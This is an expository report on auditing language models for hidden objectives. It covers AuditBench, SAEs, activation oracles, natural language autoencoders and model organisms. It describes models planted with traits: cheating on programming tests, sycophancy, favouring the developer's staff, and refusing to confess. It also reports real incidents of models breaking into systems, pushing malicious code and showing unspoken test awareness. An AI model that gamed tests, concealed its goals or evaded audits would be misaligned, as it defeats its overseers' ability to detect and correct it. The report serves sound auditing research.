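Testing on a single hidden objective gives little evidence about which methods work in general. AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. The versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour (example conversations or invented documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess. The milder training gives the model evasive replies to copy, and the stricter training also penalises confessions.

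The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made its ten guesses. Each overall success rate comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
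| User sampling with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The target continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Petri | The investigator reads the results of 50 earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The investigator sees replies with an "honesty" vector added | 22.3% |

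In the top three set-ups, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. So the improvement came from the number and variety of the prompts.

The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which turns a middle-layer activation directly into word predictions. They helped mainly on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same milder training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stricter training, no tool of any kind beat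 chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor can't know which of these groups a real model resembles.

Honesty steering did worst because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. The vector came from contrasting honest with dishonest responses, but adding it seems to have made the models more willing to confess without making their confessions more accurate. An auditor who assumed from the vector's label that it made the models honest would have believed the false confessions.

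A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. The add-on scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. Those baselines differ from the ones in the table, so its lead over the table's 58.0% may not be real.

Some audits may fail because the target model rarely shows its planted behaviour, rather than because the tools are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models from a smaller set built on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to exceed the original Qwen's rate by over 20 points at the lower end of the confidence interval. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models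 show their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, but some may still show it too rarely for an investigator to be expected to find it.

### Two cases where the tools disagreed

Some AuditBench models express scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. In the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur less than 1% of the time, but the benchmark allows 672 such comparisons (12 tools on 56 models), so a few large gaps could appear by chance. The transcripts make a real effect more likely, because the SAE showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy until the bias came out. Other tools still did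 better on this model, with activation oracles succeeding in 14 runs and two of the prompt-generating tools in 15.

Other models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped find this favouritism. User sampling with generated prompts found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. In this method, the target writes the user's side of the conversation, and it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff from different companies.

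The difference probably arises because the SAEs, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 generic questions. If nobody in those questions claims to work at Anthropic, the favouritism does not become active, and even a perfect dictionary would not reveal it. A question about the model's views may be enough to activate the topic of opposition to AI regulation, but favouritism is a rule that links a kind of user to a kind of reply, so an auditor needs to read activations from a conversation in which the rule applies.

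### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Tools that did well in separate tests often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest several causes.

Often the investigator didn't use the tool it was offered. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so even a perfect tool could have changed the outcome in only a third of those runs.

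A tool can also lead investigators away from better habits. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them asked questions based on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. This helped with some traits and hurt with others. Success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for deference to users who are wrong, the planted trait closest to this report's example of sycophancy, but fell from 60 to 37 for a strong concern with animal welfare.

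Investigators sometimes have good evidence and still don't reach the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this explicitly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy.

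Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap. Until then, a tool's success rate in AuditBench depends on both the tool and the agent using it, so a low rate doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.

### When the model's own explanation is enough

White-box tools can also look better than they are if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure what the tools add beyond asking. It uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case has ten fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to do so only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

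Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to cite a false rule that uses entirely different fields, and the rest did not learn to give explanations. The auditor, another AI model, saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
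|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributes to the decision. It was the best tool when the explanations were absent or false, but asking the model worked better when they were true. SAEs, the logit lens and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

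Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. For an ideal predictor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has the rest. If the tool only repeats what a truthful explanation contains, $I$ is zero and so is the gain.

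To see why most tools failed, the researchers analysed what made each tool's score for a field vary. Whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% or less for SAE and logit-lens scores. Nearly half of the variation in logit-lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The SAE and logit-lens scores reflected what the case was about, but the auditor needed to know which facts the model acted on. Similarly, a model can represent a user's error without caring about correcting it. However, Pando's rules are short checklists in a small model, and values may not be like that.

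### Activation oracles

Two newer methods describe an activation in ordinary language rather than as a list of features, so they don't require a concept to have a discrete unit.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the target model on some text, records its activations, and gives the oracle a question preceded by one placeholder for each activation. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $\mathbf{v}$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues from

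$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The scaling makes activations from all layers equally strong. Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the target had received, whether a statement was true, and which words came before or after the recorded ones.

The main test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such a model, but it named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. With models that follow a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method in two of the three secret-keeping tests.

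An oracle always gives an answer, even with little evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses. The question itself can prompt an invented answer. In oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented a theory about memorable brand names.

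*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses a subtler problem called text inversion. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees. An oracle might reconstruct the user's sentence from the activation, use its own knowledge to determine that the sentence is false, and report that the assistant knew. The report would look like evidence of sycophancy even if the assistant had not detected the error. Secret words are a good test because they don't appear in the text, but most questions in an audit of values concern things that can be inferred from the text.

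### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the target model that describes activations the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds them the reconstructor. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the activations. The main training then repeats a loop:

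1. Record an activation $\mathbf{h}$ from the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The verbaliser receives $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression so that $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ moves closer to $\mathbf{h}$.
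5. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that led to a small error and penalising drift from its original style.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the loop.

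### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Probably no one would have built a probe for this in advance.

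In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model relied on an answer it had already worked out. References to deception appeared only when it wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also indicated that the model had relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

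Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the descriptions revealed unspoken test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding (where the model never mentioned being tested), 26% from a standard programming benchmark, and under 1% from real conversations. A transcript counted as test-aware if any of 50 randomly chosen descriptions mentioned a test. This rule magnifies errors, since a false mention in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$). The low rate in real conversations suggests that false mentions are rarer than that, at least in ordinary use.

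Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. They are right that these checks don't establish that the model believed it was being tested. The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than contained such remarks.

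### Results on the planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the hidden-objective game again with an AI investigator. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the invented Oxford documents. Without access to the target's training data, the investigator found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

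The SAE again found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but no feature for exploiting reward models. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study. This may be partly because the NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from those documents. An auditor can start an NLA this way for any model whose weights are available. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases in general, while those from one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

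When a search has a 15% success rate, a failure is almost as uninformative as a missing feature in a dictionary with low recall, since it lowers a 50% probability that the value is present only to 46%. Ten independent searches would have an 80% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.85^{10}$), but the auditor would have to pick the right report out of ten. When the investigator could search the model's initial training text, it found the Oxford documents almost at once, and using the NLA as well gave no further benefit.

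### Invented descriptions

NLA descriptions can contain false claims. One description, produced while the model was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. However, they could test these patterns only on claims about the text, while an audit depends on claims about the model's internal reasoning.

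The training objective can't distinguish true descriptions from false ones. Write $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor, and let $\pi$ be any one-to-one swap of descriptions. Apply the swap after the verbaliser and undo it before the reconstructor:

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(\mathbf{h})))\big) = R(V(\mathbf{h}))$$

If $\pi$ swaps "the assistant believes the user" and "the assistant thinks the user is wrong", every such description is false, but the reconstruction and the score don't change. This is a version of Šekrst and Geld's main objection, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early case where descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same activations better.

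The initial training on truthful summaries and the penalty for drifting from it make such a swap less likely. Both concern what a text says, so they probably constrain claims about the model's attitudes less than claims about the topic.

An intervention can test directly whether two words in a description have been swapped. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers to users who had asked for odd ones. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often. If the two words had been swapped, the edit should have made odd numbers less frequent. This is good evidence for one claim in one artificial setting, and the model's original behaviour was fragile enough that the researchers couldn't reproduce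 it through Anthropic's public service.

There is also evidence that the descriptions reflect more than the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same messages through copies of a model with different secret words. Each copy's own word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. Paraphrasing the input could not explain this, since the messages were the same. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the secret word for most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

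A natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions can get worse even as its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing mathematical methods and a book's historical period, while reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones for a short final stretch of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

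One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is similar to determining whether an assistant was sycophantic or merely mistaken. The model is given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it gets the last question wrong, the NLA's description is tested on whether it shows if the model would have made the same error without the mark. The descriptions got better at this early in training and then stopped improving, whatever the design of the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether the user's opinion caused an answer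 can remove the opinion from the prompt and ask again.

### How realistic planted traits are

Success on model organisms matters only if real values leave similar traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a strong reason for doubt. They ran 33 model organisms and their original models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

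$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

The differences revealed the planted trait even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary", and adding the differences to the model's activations made it write about cakes. An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms after at most five questions. Without this information, the best investigator identified it for 39% with up to 50 questions.

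The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their special training data and, in two of three models, better at predicting unrelated text. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary web text into the training data, the investigators could no longer reliably identify the subject of the special training, though some models also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

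A simple calculation suggests why broad training is harder to read. Suppose training teaches $k$ things, and each shifts the average activation by the same amount in its own orthogonal direction. The total shift then has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of those directions. A narrow organism has $k = 1$, so the total shift is in the direction of the trait. With $k = 100$ the cosine similarity is 0.1, and an auditor who translated the shift into words would get a mixture of the things taught.

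*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 model organisms made by seven training methods and matched for how strongly they show their quirk. How easily interpretability tools could find the quirk still depended heavily on the training method, and more realistic methods often made it harder to find. Training a new model on an existing organism's outputs could hide the quirk further.

Some organisms are unrealistic in a different way, because training damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 80 of Pando's models. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% for similarity to the original's. The researchers retrained the models with the same rules using a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The logit lens improved most at finding the rule in the models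 whose general ability recovered most. The damage may therefore partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens, although the evidence is only a correlation.

These findings pull in opposite directions. Narrow training can make a trait unrealistically easy to find, and damage can make it unrealistically hard. The proposed remedies conflict as well. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as the trait can survive, while Wang, Bau and Wallace warn against adding chat data indiscriminately, because some organisms made that way lost chat quality and reasoned less naturally. They prefer to average the trained weights with the original ones:

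$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ brings the organism closer to the original model but weakens the trait.

No recipe for planting a value fully reproduces one that arises from many kinds of training at once. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such a value may be harder to find than their planted ones. For example, an assistant could become sycophantic because human raters slightly preferred agreement across thousands of unrelated conversations. Its training data would then contain no document describing the trait and no set of examples devoted mainly to it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests tools on behaviour that nobody planted, on the grounds that it is unclear whether success on planted behaviour carries over. NLAs did help explain one fault that nobody planted, Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, but the auditors had already seen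 the strange replies and only had to find the cause.

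## How an audit should proceed when the methods disagree

An auditor of an ordinary model has no planted trait to check results against. If a probe and a behavioural test disagree, the auditor has to work out which method's assumptions failed, and this is much easier if the auditor wrote those assumptions down in advance.

### Stating the claim

"The assistant is honest" is too vague to audit, because probes, steering and conversations would each test something different. A usable claim specifies whether it is about what the model represents, values or does, and in which situations. For the assistant that agrees with its users, an auditor might write:

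- It represents users' factual errors in short English conversations about facts it knows.
- It corrects at least 95% of those errors when customers make them.
- As the default assistant, it favours correcting users over pleasing them, whether or not it suspects a test.

The claim about representation requires a probe that works on new topics and beats both random directions and a simple text search. The claim about behaviour requires only a large, representative sample of customer conversations. The claim about values requires conversations in which correcting the customer conflicts with pleasing them, evidence of what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, and ideally an intervention that changes its choices without changing its knowledge.

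Some disagreements disappear at this stage because the methods tested different claims and neither has failed. For example, a probe may detect that the user is wrong while the model agrees with the user anyway. This result supports the claim about representation and counts against the claim about behaviour.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report partly does this. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on LessWrong, the report covers the company's most capable models as of 15 July 2026 and distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only on specific ones. An auditor of sycophancy needs the same distinction,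 because an assistant that flatters everyone is far easier to catch than one that flatters only its developer's staff.

### Choosing tests that fail for different reasons

The methods can miss sycophancy for different reasons. A probe fails if its labels are wrong or its training texts are too narrow, and a dictionary fails if it has no entry for the concept. A behavioural test fails if the model acts differently when nobody is testing it. The auditor should choose methods that share as few of these weaknesses as possible.

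Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before testing, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive its users. A probe catches 80% of models with the trait and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. A behavioural test catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. If the two tests' errors are independent, two positive results give odds of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}\times\frac{0.6}{0.05} \approx 10.7$$

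to 1, or a probability of 91%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Probe | Behavioural test | Probability that the model has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 91% |
| Positive | Negative | 27% |
| Negative | Positive | 23% |
| Negative | Negative | 1% |

With these error rates, a false alarm is much rarer than a miss. So when the tests disagree, the model is more than twice as likely to have the trait as it was before testing, whichever test is positive.

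The 91% figure holds only if the two methods' errors are independent. The probe's positive result alone gives 47%. If the person grading the behavioural test has seen the probe's result and copies it, the 60% and 5% rates no longer apply. The second positive adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 47%.

Tests can share a weakness in less obvious ways. Two probes trained on the same labelled lies will repeat the same labelling errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran scenarios that tempted the model to overlook another copy's misconduct, and found nothing concerning. But Anthropic relied largely on Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the results, as it acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If the older model also tolerates misconduct by other copies, it could miss that tolerance in Opus 4.6.

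Auditors can use model organisms to check whether the probe and the behavioural test miss the same models. Out of 100 organisms with the trait, the probe in the example misses about 20. A behavioural test whose errors were independent of the probe's would catch about 12 of those. If it caught only two, the two methods would be failing on mostly the same models, and the auditor should replace one of the methods.

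### Fixing the criteria in advance

METR also objects that Anthropic did not say, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Without such a standard, a developer can dismiss each new incident as minor.

An auditor who plans to steer against sycophancy could set two criteria beforehand. Steering must reduce agreement with wrong users by at least 20 percentage points more than random vectors of the same length do, and it must reduce agreement with users who are right by less than 2%. The second criterion determines how many true claims to test. If the model still agrees with all 150 true claims in a test, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the loss is below 2%, because a 2% loss would produce that result only about 5% of the time ($0.98^{150}$).

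The auditor should also choose the steering layer and strength on one set of conversations and report results from another. Trying five layers at four strengths means running 20 tests. If steering does nothing and each test independently has a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one will look significant 64% of the time.

Criteria set in advance can also help settle disputes about what a result means. The newer Claude models attacked outsiders much less than Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. Researchers could test this by suppressing the models' internal representation of being tested. The attack rate should stay low if training is the reason and rise if awareness is. Both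 sides could agree beforehand on how large a rise would count, and on a comparison with random vectors in case the intervention disrupts the models in other ways.

### Looking for a subspace before a single direction

In a one-unit audit, the auditor steers along one direction and, if the model's behavior doesn't change, may conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. If directions are redundant, that conclusion can be wrong for every direction the auditor tries. Suppose an assistant gives in to users' mistaken claims 60% of the time, and either of two directions is enough to sustain that rate. Removing one at a time leaves the rate at 60%, so the auditor discards both, even though removing them together would have lowered it to 15%.

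It is therefore better to start with a small set of directions, which together span a subspace, and then try to shrink it:

1. Collect examples of several kinds of sycophancy, varying the topic and wording within each kind, and hold one kind out.
2. Fit probes that use one, two, four and eight directions. Keep the smallest number beyond which results on the held-out kind stop improving.
3. Remove the whole subspace while the model runs, and compare the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size.
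4. Put the directions back one at a time to see which of them matter.

If the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions, made orthogonal and of length one, step 3 replaces each activation with

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - UU^{\top}\mathbf{a}$$

Step 4 tests whether a single direction accounts for the whole effect, so the auditor doesn't have to assume it. The disadvantage is that a larger subspace is more likely to include unrelated concepts and accidental patterns from the training data. The comparison with random subspaces guards only against general damage, so the auditor also has to check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

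Some patterns are not linear, and no subspace will isolate them neatly. An auditor can look for these with a more flexible classifier, but its success is harder to interpret. Like an activation oracle, the classifier might itself infer that a user is wrong, so the auditor should check that it outperforms an equally flexible classifier given only the text.

### Investigating a disagreement

Even with well-chosen tests, the results will sometimes conflict. For each of six common conflicts, the table lists likely explanations and a test that would help distinguish between them.

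| Disagreement | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is positive but steering has no effect | The model doesn't use the information; other components do the same work; the direction, layer or strength is wrong | Remove the whole subspace, then repeat at other layers |
| Steering works but also changes other traits | The training examples mixed the traits; the traits share a mechanism; the push is too strong | Rebuild the vector from examples that separate the traits, and try it at lower strengths |
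| The probe is positive but no SAE feature matches | Several features share the concept; the dictionary lacks it; the probe relies on wording | Probe the SAE's reconstruction and its remainder separately, on texts with matched wording |
| There is an internal signal but no matching behaviour | The model notices something but doesn't act on it; it suspects a test; the signal is a false alarm | Make the suspected motives conflict, with and without suppressing test awareness |
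| There is behaviour but no internal signal | The auditor read the wrong layer, token or conversation; many narrow habits produce the behaviour; the model is sincerely mistaken | Read activations from the conversations in which the behaviour occurred, and ask about the same fact neutrally |
| The result reverses with persona or context | The reading follows the current character; a confounder has changed sides; the value applies differently there | Vary the persona and the suspected confounder separately, and see whether choices reverse too |

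The best next test is the one whose result would differ most between the explanations. For the first row, suppose the auditor considers three explanations equally likely: the model doesn't use the information, other directions at the same layer have the same effect (redundancy), or the layer is wrong. Suppose also that removing the subspace at that layer has a 5% chance of changing the behaviour under the first explanation, 80% under the second and 30% under the third. If the behaviour changes, the probability of redundancy rises to 70%. If it doesn't, redundancy falls to 11%, the wrong layer rises to 38%, and the first explanation reaches only 51%. A second null result is therefore a reason to try other layers, and still only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

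The fourth and fifth rows call for different responses. An internal signal without the behaviour is a reason to investigate further, since a model can also represent deception when it is reading a novel or detecting a scam. Behaviour without an internal signal is already a finding. If a model has attacked real people, the attack is no less serious because a probe detected nothing, although the probe result may affect what the developer should fix.

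An auditor can nearly always find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result, so the follow-up test must be able to prove the proposed explanation wrong. The auditor should also decide beforehand how many rounds of testing to run. If the methods still disagree after that, the auditor should publish both results and claim only what both support. For example, the evidence might establish that the assistant represents its users' errors and corrects 97% of them in customer service, but leave open whether it values honesty.

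### What would justify a claim of absence

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden bad values. In the invented audit, two negative results lowered the probability of a deceptive tendency to about 1%. That estimate depends on both tests working as well on this model as they did on the models used to measure their error rates.

If the error rates do carry over, overlap between the tests does limited harm. The probe misses only 20% of models with the trait, so both tests can't miss more than 20%, and the probability after two negatives is at most about 2.5%. A blind spot that the model organisms did not reveal is more dangerous. Say that half of all models with the trait suppress it whenever they suspect a test, and that both the probe and the behavioural test then give the same results as for a harmless model. Two negatives now leave a probability of 5.7%. Further tests with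 the same blind spot can never bring it below

$$\frac{pb}{pb + 1 - p} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%$$

where $p$ is the initial probability and $b$ is the share of models with the trait that fall in the blind spot. By contrast, a single negative from a test without the blind spot, with the same error rates as the behavioural test, would lower the probability from 5.7% to 2.5%.

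In its Risk Report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among the report's limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that most of this argument depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the mechanisms Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, a thorough search that finds none is good evidence that there is none. In the invented audit, this premise would make $b$ close to zero. The premise is hard to establish because a model that could hide its goals might also hide its ability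 to do so.

METR has questioned this premise. In its March review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. The model could probably recognise that test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had also not used strong methods, such as further training, to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning. The alignment assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested that it might have missed other faults too.

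Auditors can use that last point to estimate what share of faults they find. If they find 15 faults and users later report 5 others of the same kind, the auditors found at most 75% of such faults. The true share is probably lower, because there will be some faults that neither group found.

METR examined the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

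The reviewers accepted a conclusion about risk but did not agree that the evidence ruled out bad values. An argument from limited capability can justify using a model today, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the models' values stay the same. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

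A claim that something is absent also depends on where the auditor looked. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

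Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search works. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$), and the people behind this search already knew what the four looked like. The August report was also incomplete because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during UK AISI's test. Anthropic published its assessment of them on 23 October, eleven weeks after UK AISI first reported the incident.

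Ruling out a rare trait requires a very large search. If $n$ independent conversations contain no case of a trait, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. About 30 clean conversations can therefore rule out a trait that appears in one conversation in ten. Ruling out one that appears in one conversation in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations, or about 600,000 if the detector catches only half of the cases. An audit can therefore support much stronger claims about pervasive misalignment than about context-dependent misalignment.

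An auditor could reasonably claim that a particular trait is absent under these conditions:

1. The claim names the trait and the situations it covers.
2. The tests have found similar traits in models whose traits the auditor didn't know, including traits that came from broad training.
3. The search covered enough of the situations to detect the trait at a rate that would matter.
4. Researchers tried to train the model to hide the trait, and the tests still found it.
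5. At least one test doesn't depend on the model believing that it is in real use.

The auditor should also keep some tests out of the developer's training process. A test becomes weaker evidence once models are trained to do well on it, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

Even then, the claim applies only to the version the auditor tested. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably well aligned partly because it was similar to Opus 4.5. METR replied that scale and training might have changed too much for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

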